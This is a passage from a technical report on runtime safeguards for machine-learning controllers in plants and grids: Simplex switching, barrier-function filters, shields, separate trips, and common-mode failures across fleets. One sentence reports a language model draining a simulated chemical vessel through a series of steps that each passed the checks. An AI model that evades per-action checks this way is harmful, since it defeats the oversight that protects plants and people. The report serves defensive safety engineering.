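|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly upkeep | −$150,000 | −$150,000 |
| Expected yearly cost of extra accidents | – | −$200,000 |
| Net yearly gain | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Time to recover $1.5 million | 6 years | 30 years |

Few control systems stay in service for 30 years, so the owner would probably never recover the money. The chance of any extra accident within 20 years is only about 4%, so the accounts will almost certainly not show one. A manager who judges the project by its results will see $250,000 saved every year and conclude that it succeeded.

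The result depends heavily on how often the owner retrains the model. If $150,000 pays for three retrainings a year, each with a $50,000 round of tests, monthly retraining would cost $600,000, which is more than the whole saving. A less accurate model that needs retraining only once a year could be better value.

The owner can also try to remove the added risk. Running further from the pressure limit might cut the saving to $300,000 and the demands to 0.2 a year. The extra accidents would then cost $50,000 a year, leaving a net gain of $100,000 and a payback of 15 years. Alternatively, the owner could install a trip that fails on one demand in 1,000, which would bring accidents back to 0.0005 a year and keep the full saving. If that trip cost another $1 million to install and $20,000 a year to test, the owner would recover the total of $2.5 million in about 11 years.

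Some plants also have a maximum accident frequency, set by the company or a regulator. If the limit is 0.001 a year, the original proposal exceeds it at 0.0025, and so would a version that paid for itself in six months. Running further from the pressure limit only just meets the accident limit, at 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. The better trip meets it comfortably, but the owner must then show that the new trip fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

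## Conventional safeguards around a learned controller

Showing that a learned controller almost never takes a dangerous action can require thousands of tests, and retraining may mean repeating them. A plant can avoid much of this work by accepting that the controller will make mistakes and putting a simpler system, called a runtime safeguard, between it and the equipment. The safeguard checks each action while the plant is running, then passes it on, changes it or gives control to a backup. Engineers still have to prove that the safeguard works, but this is usually easier than proving the controller safe because the safeguard is smaller and follows explicit rules.

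### Fixed limits

The simplest safeguard compares each proposed set-point with a minimum, a maximum and a largest permitted change. It passes on any set-point within these limits and replaces any other with the nearest permitted value or the last accepted one. The limits belong in the conventional controller that receives the set-point, where the learned software cannot change them.

This works well when the plant can tolerate every permitted value, however long it lasts. For example, a chilled-water set-point that is two degrees too low mainly wastes electricity. But fixed limits don't depend on the plant's state. Opening a water tank's inlet is harmless when the tank is empty but dangerous when it is nearly full. Because the outlet might close at any time, the only fixed limit that could prevent an overflow by itself is one that keeps the inlet shut.

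Checking actions one at a time also misses harmful sequences. In Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, one language model drained a vessel through a series of changes that each passed the checks.

### How early a safeguard must act

In an invented example, a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres and its level must stay below 4.00 metres. A learned controller fills it when electricity is cheap, through an inlet that delivers up to 50 litres a second. With the outlet shut, full inflow raises the level by 5 millimetres a second. The safeguard can close the inlet valve, which takes 40 seconds.

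The safeguard has to allow for all the water that could arrive before the valve is shut, and for errors in the level reading.

| Cause | Calculation | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is 8 seconds old | 8 × 5 mm | 40 mm |
| The safeguard checks only every 2 seconds | 2 × 5 mm | 10 mm |
| The valve takes 40 seconds to close, at half of full flow on average | 40 × 2.5 mm | 100 mm |
| The sensor may read too low | – | 30 mm |
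| Total | | 180 mm |

In general, the margin is

m = r · (d + s + v/2) + e,

where r is the fastest possible rise, d the measurement delay, s the time between checks, v the valve's closing time and e the sensor error. The safeguard must start closing the valve when the reading is 3.82 metres. At full inflow, that is 36 seconds before the reading would reach the limit.

More than half of the margin comes from the valve. A valve that closes in 10 seconds would cut the margin to 105 millimetres, whereas checking the level ten times as often would reduce it by only 9 millimetres. A mechanical stop that prevents the valve from opening beyond 60% would cut the margin to 96 millimetres, because less water would flow in and the valve would have less distance to travel. The tank would then fill more slowly. The owner could claim the smaller margin only if the learned software could not override the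 stop.

### Simplex: switching to a simple controller

The Simplex arrangement has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally designed for testing and updating complex controllers on critical equipment. Engineers have since applied it to deep learning.

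The monitor takes the current state and the learned controller's proposed action, and checks whether the simple controller could still keep the process safe after that action. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the simple controller can keep the process safe from there. A state can be within every limit without being recoverable. At 3.95 metres with the valve fully open, the tank is still below its limit, but the level will rise another 100 millimetres while the valve closes. At the same level with the valve half open, closing takes 20 seconds and adds only 25 millimetres, so the state is recoverable. A common switching rule shrinks the recoverable region by the largest change possible in one control step, and gives control to the simple controller as soon as the process leaves the smaller region.

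*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this on a microgrid, a small grid that can run by itself, in an industrial real-time simulator. A neural network had to keep the voltage of a solar installation within 3% of 480 volts. The simple controller was a droop controller, a standard proportional type, and the researchers calculated a region in which it provably keeps the voltage within those limits. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicted whether the network's next action could take the voltage out of that region, allowing for the largest possible prediction error.

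A monitor that switches too early wastes the learned controller's ability. To check for this, Damare and colleagues replaced the learned controller with one that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps on average, and without it the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2. That margin of about three steps is roughly 9 milliseconds, which is enough for power electronics but would be too short for the tank's valve.

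The neural network brought the voltage to its target about 30% sooner than the droop controller, and it never triggered a switch in those comparison runs. The droop controller kept its original design, so retuning it might have reduced the difference. The region depends on a mathematical model of the microgrid. The model's voltages differed from the simulator's by at most 0.21%, while the monitor switched at an average of 0.46% below the limit.

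Control also has to return to the network eventually. Damare and colleagues allow this only when the voltage is likely to stay clear of the switching threshold for several steps, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating.

### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely, even when a slight change to its action would have been enough. A safety filter looks for the smallest correction that keeps the process inside a safe region. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give the standard optimisation problem, which in slightly simplified form is

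minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here x is the state of the process, k(x) is the action that the learned controller proposes, and u is the action that the filter sends to the equipment. The function f describes how the process moves by itself, and g describes how an action changes that movement. The function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the term with ∇h(x) is the rate at which h changes. The function α limits how fast the process may approach the edge. It grows with h, so the limit tightens as the process gets closer.

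For the tank, h can be the distance to the limit in millimetres and u the valve opening from 0 to 1. With the outlet shut, h falls by 5u millimetres a second. If the engineer chooses α(h) = 0.02h, the condition becomes 5u ≤ 0.02h, and at 100 millimetres below the limit the valve may be at most 40% open. When the learned controller proposes 70%, the filter sends 40%. It passes on a proposal of 30% unchanged. (To allow for the measurement delay and the sensor error, the engineer would also lower the limit used in the calculation.)

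This calculation is easy once someone has found a suitable h and α. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the main difficulty as finding a region the equipment can keep the system inside, given the limits of its actuators. If the engineer had chosen α(h) = 0.1h, the filter would have left the valve fully open until the water was 50 millimetres below the limit. The water would then have risen another 100 millimetres while the valve closed, ending up 50 millimetres above the limit even though the filter worked as designed. With 0.02h, the valve never has to close by more than 2% of its travel per second, which is within its maximum of 2.5%.

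A predictive safety filter looks for a safe plan at every step instead of calculating the whole safe region in advance. The version that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* considers short plans that keep all predicted states within their limits and end in a region where a known controller can keep the process safe indefinitely. From these, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the learned controller's proposal. The filter carries out that action and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one and then uses the known controller.

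In the tank example, the backup plan is to close the valve, and the final region contains every state with the valve shut and the water below the limit. The valve takes 40 seconds to close, so the plan has to cover at least that long. If the process model is uncertain, the filter uses tighter limits for later steps, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

### Shields for choices from a menu

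Many grid actions cannot be scaled down. A breaker, for example, is either open or closed. A shield uses the current state to predict what each possible action would do, and removes those that would violate a limit. A conventional interlock does the same with one fixed rule.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (April 2026), Malik tested a more ambitious shield as part of a two-layer grid controller in the simulator Grid2Op. The upper layer learned to choose an action, either disconnecting a single line or leaving the grid alone. The lower layer, the shield, simulated each choice one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98% of its thermal limit, the shield blocked the action and the controller did nothing.

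Malik trained the controllers on a 14-node grid and compared them with a single-layer learned policy. One test removed a line at the start of each run. Another used the controllers on a larger grid, with 59 lines, without retraining them. Each run lasted at most 200 steps. A loading of 1.00 means a line is at its thermal limit.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
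|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes, one line lost | Single-layer, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Single-layer with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Two-layer with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 59 lines, no retraining | Single-layer, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield without the upper layer | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-layer, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two-layer with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

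After a line outage, the shield more than tripled the single-layer policy's survival time. The shield rejected every action that it expected to take a line above 0.98, but the average peak loading was still 1.14. Losing a line can overload the others before the controller does anything. Doing nothing is then unsafe too, and a shield that can only veto actions cannot correct the overload.

The two-layer controller survived every step with only one veto in four runs, so most of its advantage over the shielded single-layer policy must come from better choices by the upper layer. On the larger grid, every controller lasted the full 200 steps, including the one with no shield, so that test was too easy to show whether the shield prevents collapse. The shield did reduce the two-layer controller's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87.

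The numbers come from small samples, with 20 runs for the outage test. The paper also describes the shield's design inconsistently. In one passage, the shield searches for a similar but safe action, while in the implementation notes it does nothing. Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead may miss overloads that develop later.

### A separate safety system

The safeguards described so far are part of normal control and often run on the same computers. A safety instrumented system is separate from them and can shut the process down regardless of what the learned controller proposes.

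In its guidance, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, requires protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system. Where the two share a power supply, a wiring route or a maintenance procedure, engineers have to account for failures that could affect both. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, also says in its guidance that separation helps reduce such failures.

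The US nuclear regulator's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (NRC, 1997) include separation of protection from control among the criteria for reactor trip systems. They also quote a rule that requires a backup for the trip system. In a pressurised-water reactor, the backup must start the auxiliary feedwater and trip the turbine if the reactor fails to shut down when it should. It must differ in design from the trip system and be independent of it from the sensor's output to the final device.

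For the tank, a separate system could consist of a level switch and a second inlet valve that closes in 5 seconds. If the switch responds within 1 second and is accurate to 10 millimetres, it needs a margin of 5 × (1 + 2.5) + 10 = 27.5 millimetres, so the owner could set it at 3.97 metres. The runtime safeguard then has to act earlier, because at its original setting of 3.82 metres the water could rise to 4.00 metres and set off the separate system. To keep the water below 3.96 metres, the lowest level at which the switch might react, the safeguard must act at 3.78 metres. Together, the two layers reduce the height the learned controller can use by 22 centimetres, or 5.5% of the tank.

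### GridPilot's fast path

A separate path can also protect a function from slow software. In *GridPilot*, Constantinescu and Atienza (2026) built a controller that lets a computing centre reduce its power use when the grid's frequency drops. The strictest European service of this kind, in the Nordic countries, requires the full reduction within 700 milliseconds.

GridPilot normally works in three layers. A PID loop adjusts each graphics processor 200 times a second, a statistical model predicts each machine's power use every second, and a scheduler chooses the operating point every hour. A signal from the grid bypasses the prediction and scheduling layers and goes to a "safety island", a program of fewer than 400 lines that runs on its own processor core. The program looks up the new power limit in a precomputed table and sends it directly to the graphics processors.

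In 90 trials, the power reached its new target in a median of about 97 milliseconds and a maximum of 101. The program took only a few milliseconds of that time, and the rest was the power settling. When the signal went through the ordinary software instead, the median was similar, but the slowest 1% of responses took more than 250 milliseconds, partly because the software paused to clear its memory. Even 250 milliseconds is well below 700 milliseconds, so the published figures show that the separate path made timing more predictable but do not prove that the service needed it.

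The design is useful for a plant because an engineer can review 400 lines of code and a table, and the response time no longer depends on how long a model takes to calculate. Constantinescu and Atienza also formally prove that the program finishes within 20 milliseconds, provided that the operating system gives it priority. Simple limits protect the hardware. The controller keeps each processor between 100 and 300 watts, and lowers the maximum to 200 watts if the predicted temperature exceeds 85 °C.

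However, the safety island provides a grid service and is not a safety system like a trip. It sends its commands through the same driver software as normal control. The prototype had three graphics processors and responded to an artificial signal. Its predictive layers are much simpler than a modern learned controller.

### Where safeguards break

A safeguard can become unsafe when the plant changes. If the owner of the tank installs a larger pump that delivers 80 litres a second, the level can rise by 8 millimetres a second and the margin has to grow from 180 to 270 millimetres. A safeguard still set at 3.82 metres could let the water reach 4.09 metres. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second calculation that uses softer limits, always has a solution, and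 guides the process back to where the filter works. This helps if the process can tolerate briefly exceeding its limits, but it cannot undo a spill.

Engineers can also learn the process model from data, as Kushwaha and Biron (2026) do in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. Their filter allowed no violations in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. But a safeguard with a learned model is partly a learned system, so the owner needs much of the evidence that the safeguard was supposed to make unnecessary.

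Even with a correct model, a filter that looks only one step ahead can approve a series of individually harmless steps that leads to a state with no safe action left. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) recommends planning further ahead to make this less likely, but leaves open whether its own method will always find a solution at the next step. Disturbances can also lead to such a state, even if the controller makes no mistakes. A grid that has just lost two lines may need to disconnect some customers, so the safeguard must already have that action available.

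Some harm builds up while every measurement stays within its limits. If the tank's valve is rated for 100,000 movements, it would last 27 years at ten movements a day. A learned controller that moves it 350 times a day to follow electricity prices would wear it out in about nine months. A worn valve may also close more slowly, and the 180-millimetre margin depends on the valve closing within 40 seconds. The owner could limit daily movements, but would first have to recognise wear as a risk.

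Switching controllers can disturb the process. Closing a valve abruptly can send a pressure surge through the pipe. A standby PID controller may also have built up a large integral term while it wasn't controlling the valve, which would make its output jump when it takes over. Engineers usually prevent this jump by making the standby controller track the valve's actual position. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' outputs with changing weights. This is gentler on the equipment, but a proof that the simple controller is safe does not cover the blend. If the learned controller commands the tank's valve fully open and the simple one commands it shut, equal weights leave it half open and the water keeps rising.

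A safeguard that works perfectly can still cancel most of the saving from a learned controller. Suppose the learned controller saves $10 an hour compared with the simple one, or $240 a day, and each takeover by the safeguard costs $5 in disturbed operation. If the safeguard takes over 20 times a day for 18 minutes each time, the learned controller runs for only 18 hours and the daily saving falls to 18 × 10 − 20 × 5 = $80. Owners should therefore estimate the value of a learned system from tests with the safeguard switched on.

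When a filter intervenes frequently, the cause is often that the learned controller does not account for it. The controller may keep proposing the same forbidden action, and the process then oscillates at the edge of the safe region. In Malik's outage test, the shield vetoed the single-layer policy about once every seven steps. Chen and colleagues describe another problem, in which the filter and the controller counteract each other until the process settles at a point that neither was designed to reach. In simulated obstacle-avoidance tasks, they removed some of these resting points by tuning the controller and filter together, but their method covers only linear systems.

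Training the controller with the filter in place can reduce the conflict. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a humanoid robot this way, and it then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with no filter running. A hazardous plant should still keep the filter, because without it safety would again depend on the learned controller.

### Whether the learned controller still matters for safety

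If a safeguard stops every dangerous action, the quality of the learned controller should make no difference to safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it would take the process out of the largest region where safety can be maintained. With such a filter, the process stays safe whatever the controller does, even during training, and the best controller trained with the filter performs as well in the long run as the best safe controller. In simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues saw no safety violations during training.

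The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the process starts inside the safe region, and that the process's behaviour does not change over time. All three assumptions can be false in a real plant. Malik's results show that the controller can matter a great deal when the shield is imperfect. In normal operation on the small grid, a learned policy with the shield survived an average of 188 out of 200 steps, while random actions with the same shield survived 102.

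In the simulated reactor that Beja-Battais and colleagues studied, one of the four versions broke the limit in a few runs even when the learned network supplied only the first guess for a conventional predictive controller. The predictive controller never broke the limit by itself. For a complicated process, the result of the controller's search can depend on its starting guess, so the network still had some influence on safety.

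An owner can treat the learned controller as irrelevant to safety if all of these conditions hold:

- The safeguard's limits cover every kind of harm that matters, including slow damage.
- A safe action exists in every state that the plant could reach, even after the worst disturbance the owner has to plan for, and the equipment can carry it out in time.
- The process model and its error margins still match the plant, and engineers check them again whenever the equipment changes.
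- The safeguard has the final say over the equipment, and the learned software cannot change its program, its limits or the measurements it uses.
- The safeguard works every time the plant needs it.

No real safeguard fully meets the last condition, so the learned controller still affects safety through the number of demands it places on the safeguard. If the safeguard runs on ordinary control equipment, the usual limits on the reliability an owner can claim for such equipment also apply.

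The tank comes close to meeting the conditions, because closing one valve is always safe and a separate level switch provides a backup. Its owner could retrain the learned controller every month without repeating the full safety tests, as long as someone monitors how often the safeguard and the trip activate. A grid that has just lost a line may have no action that is always safe, so its operator would have to test the learned controller and its shield together, and do so again after each retraining.

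## Failures that strike many units, or a controller and its backup, at once

A trip or a level switch protects a plant only if it still works when the learned controller has gone wrong. In a common-mode failure, one shared cause makes several units or layers fail at once. Within one plant, it can disable both a controller and its backup and lead directly to an accident. It can also affect many plants that run the same model. Even if each plant shuts down safely, losing them all in the same second can collapse the grid.

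### A controller and its backup

Suppose a safety function has two channels, either of which can stop the process, and each fails on 1 demand in 100. If they fail independently, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. The usual correction, called the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.00008, or about 1 failure in 1,000 demands. The second channel still helps, but the pair fails about ten times as often as simple multiplication suggests. A third identical channel would add almost nothing, because it reduces only the second term. Halving β would nearly halve the total.

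IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β, which gives credit for physical separation, different technologies and trained staff. It produces values of roughly 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. The checklist covers hardware, and there is no comparable record for learned controllers, so an owner who enters 2% for a learned controller is guessing.

A shared cause also makes the formula F = D × P underestimate accidents per year. In the earlier example, a learned controller raised the demands on a trip from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, which meant 0.0025 accidents a year. Now suppose that 2% of the 0.4 extra demands arise because a pressure transmitter freezes at a normal reading, and that the trip uses the same transmitter. The trip then fails on all of those demands, which adds 0.008 accidents a year. The total is about one accident in 95 years instead of one in 400. Tests of the trip alone, with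 a working transmitter, would not reveal the added risk.

A learned controller and its backup can have several such links:

| Link | How it can disable both | One way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A frozen transmitter gives both the same wrong reading | A separate sensor that works on a different physical principle |
| Training data | A learned monitor has never met the rare events that the controller's data also lacked | A backup based on explicit rules or physics |
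| Simulator | Engineers set the backup's limits in the simulator that trained the controller | Tests of the backup on the real equipment |
| Supplier | One team's misunderstanding of the process enters both products | A second supplier and separately written requirements |
| Cloud service | A lost connection stops both the controller and its monitor | A fallback that runs on site |
| Update | One faulty release changes both on the same night | Separate release dates and access rights |

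The simulator is easy to overlook because it is not part of the installed system. In the water-tank example, the safeguard's margin of 180 millimetres assumed that the inlet valve closes in 40 seconds. If the real valve needs 80 seconds, the margin should have been 280 millimetres. A controller trained in the same simulator has learned to fill the tank close to a limit that the safeguard can't enforce. The separate level switch would still work because it closes a different valve.

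### The same model at many sites

In a hypothetical fleet of 100 battery stations, each station supplies 30 MW, and its controller wrongly trips it in 1% of grid disturbances. If the controllers fail independently, an average of one station trips per disturbance, and ten or more trip together in about one disturbance in 13 million. If all the stations run the same model and receive the same signals, none trips in 99% of disturbances, and all of them trip in the other 1%, so the grid loses 3,000 MW at once.

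Both fleets lose an average of 30 MW per disturbance, so availability statistics for a single station cannot distinguish them. With 20 disturbances a year, the identical fleet would drop out about once every five years.

Real fleets are likely to fall in between, since stations in different places measure different voltages. If a tenth of each station's wrong trips came from causes that affect the whole fleet, a total loss would happen in 0.1% of disturbances, or about once in 50 years.

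Continental Europe keeps reserves for sudden losses of about this size. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), published by the Italian energy regulator ARERA, describes how operators decide the amount. Traditionally they covered the worst combination of outages they expected, 3,000 MW in either direction. The fleet would use up that entire reserve, and a fleet with ten more stations would exceed it.

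Members of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, adopted the new method in December 2025, according to its *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*. They start from a reserve of 3,000 MW, simulate at least 200 years of operation, and add 100 MW at a time until the reserve falls short no more than once in 20 years. If a fleet slightly larger than the reserve dropped out every five years, it would break that limit by itself. But the simulation draws its outages from a list of grid elements whose loss matters. A hundred small stations would probably not appear on that list as one item unless the operators knew that they shared a model, which depends on what suppliers have to disclose.

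### Precedents from simple shared logic

Power grids have already had large common-mode problems with small devices. None of the cases below involved machine learning. The devices followed fixed rules that were reasonable for one device but dangerous when thousands followed them at the same time.

*Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), explains that until 2011 solar installations in Germany were set to switch off when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. A high frequency means surplus power, so one installation switching off helps slightly. On a sunny day, however, about 9 GW could have switched off at once, three times what the European reserve could replace. The setting was also at the limit of what operators normally plan for, since those in continental Europe allow the frequency to settle up to 0.2 Hz away from 50 Hz, according to ENTSO-E's *Load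 Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Engineers found this problem in a study before it caused a blackout, but correcting it took years. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from a German forum on grid technology, counted about 315,000 systems that needed new settings, even after exempting small rooftop systems. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that the work was delayed because grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. Meanwhile, another study had found a similar problem at 49.5 Hz, where wind, biomass and other plants with 27 GW of capacity would have switched off.

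A shared fault affected solar plants in California on 16 August 2016. The Blue Cut fire caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line, which protection cleared in about 42 milliseconds. Solar plants then cut their output by 1,178 MW, although none had lost its connection. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that calculated a frequency below 57 Hz from the distorted voltage and tripped within 10 milliseconds. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. Inverters supplying about another 450 MW paused because the voltage was low. Once investigators knew what to look for, they found ten more such events up to May 2017.

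Buying from different manufacturers would not have been a complete defence. A table in a NERC standard listed an "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz, and many manufacturers took this to mean that their inverters had to trip at that frequency, when NERC meant only that they were allowed to. Solar plants also kept dropping out during ordinary faults after the first repairs. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four more disturbances between March and June 2024, one of which reduced output by 1,046 MW across 28 solar and wind units.

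Data centres in Virginia caused the opposite problem, a sudden loss of demand. On 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and automatic equipment kept reconnecting the line to test whether the fault had gone. This produced six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres switch to backup power if they detect three dips within a minute, and they stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that about 1,260 MW of the total loss of about 1,500 MW came at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, 60 data centres were involved.

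The grid coped easily that time, but the losses have grown. PJM reports a similar event in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026, when demand fell by about 3,800 MW after a single line failed. In the 2026 event, the first data centres to disconnect pushed the voltage up, which made a second group of about 1,100 MW disconnect too. Six days earlier, the US energy regulator FERC had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such loads, but requirements to stay connected during voltage dips are not due until 2027.

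Two features of these cases also apply to learned controllers. Every device could pass its own tests, because the danger came from so many devices responding the same way. The trigger was a routine fault that protection had cleared correctly, so testing only for extreme events would have missed it.

Learned controllers could be better or worse than these devices. Inverter manufacturers found the bad frequency reading by playing recorded waveforms back into their products, and could then correct it with a time delay. Engineers can also replay a disturbance through a neural network, but reproducing one failure doesn't show which other combinations of measurements would cause it. A supplier could send a corrected model to every site overnight, whereas the German repair involved hundreds of thousands of installations. However, such an update could also introduce a new fault at all the sites at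 once.

### Whether different designs fail differently

The obvious remedy is to use several different designs and hope they make different mistakes. Software engineers have tried this since the late 1970s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote.

The best-known test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests on all 27 programs.

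Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. In two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults tended to be subtle. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

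In Knight and Leveson's published counts, a randomly chosen program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and a randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times. The pair was therefore about 54 times as reliable as one program, but would have been about 1,900 times as reliable if the programs had failed independently. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 2%, which is a good result for diversity, though much worse than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the programs were short and mostly written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not reject the method, but they advised against relying on it where a failure could endanger lives until more evidence was available.

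Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate teams would fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program fails on input x. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice two programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Suppose nobody gets 90% of inputs wrong, and one programmer in ten makes a mistake on each of the other 10%. The average program fails on 1 input in 100, and two programs fail together on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 of inputs, or 1 in 1,000. This matches the beta-factor example with β = 0.1, even though the teams worked separately and had only the problem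 in common.

The same reasoning applies to learned systems. Two vendors may train different networks on different data, and both networks may still fail on a rare voltage pattern because it is hard to recognise. Tests cannot easily rule this out. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence where the required reliability is extremely high. Even when the required reliability is more modest, an owner who wants to show directly that two channels fail together on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000 needs about 30,000 demands without a joint failure, the same number as for a single system with that failure rate.

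*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviewed the research and found clear evidence that diversity makes systems more reliable, but no agreement on how much. Language models have since revived interest in the method because they make extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. But if one model writes all the versions, they may have more in common than versions written by 27 students.

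Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, covering 71 models, pairs that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. On another set, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. The agreement among accurate models may come partly from mistakes in the answer keys, which would make good models look wrong in the same way. It also fits Eckhardt and Lee's account, since better models have only the hard questions left to get wrong.

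Voting works badly when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Averaging numerical forecasts has a similar limit. If n forecasts have errors of equal size σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average is

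σ · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Averaging three forecasts reduces the error by only 8% when the correlation is 0.77, but by 32% when it is 0.2. ERCOT's practice of averaging seven kinds of forecasting model therefore reduces error only to the extent that those models err in different directions.

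These figures come from general-purpose language models, which learn from much of the same text. Controllers trained on their own plants' records may have less in common, while those trained in one vendor's simulator may have more. Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for learned plant controllers. The results apply most directly to plans to have one language model check another's actions. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

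### Defences and what they cost

The strongest defence for a single plant is a backup that works on a different principle. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use deliberately different methods. If θ_A and θ_B describe the difficulty of each input for the two methods, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be small, or even negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. A float switch in a tank does not use electricity prices or training data, so an input that causes the learned controller to fail is unlikely to affect it. But the owner has to pay for a second sensor, a second valve and the skills to maintain both, and the second system adds its own false alarms. If each system stops the plant without cause once in ten years, together they do so once in five.

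For a fleet, engineers can often keep the shared design and make the units respond less abruptly. Germany did this with its solar inverters, which now reduce their output step by step as the frequency rises instead of all switching off at 50.2 Hz, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*. FNN's options for older equipment included spreading the cut-off frequencies across different types of inverter. Suppliers could similarly give learned controllers a limit on how fast they change power and a random delay before they reconnect. This costs little, though a battery with such a limit earns less from services that pay for speed.

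Staggered updates limit how many units a faulty release can reach. A supplier might install a new model at five of the 100 battery stations and wait a month before continuing. During that month, a fault in the new model can remove at most 150 MW. But the wait will reveal only frequent faults. At 20 disturbances a year, a fault that appears in 1% of disturbances has a less than 2% chance of appearing within a month. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the supplier would have to wait for 299 disturbances, or about 15 years. The supplier also has to support two versions at once, and urgent security fixes reach the last stations late.

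Capping the share of capacity that one model controls limits the damage even from a fault that nobody has found. If no model may control more than 1,000 MW, the fleet needs three models, and the failure of any one removes a third of the reserve. The cap also raises assurance costs. In the earlier example of ten water works, a learned controller gained $250,000 a year over conventional optimisers, for $150,000 of shared assurance. If the owner installed two different controllers at five works each, and each controller needed nearly the full set of tests, assurance would cost close to $300,000 and erase the advantage. A cheaper way to meet the cap is to leave part of the fleet on conventional control, which needs no second round of machine-learning tests.

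### Nuclear policy on digital control

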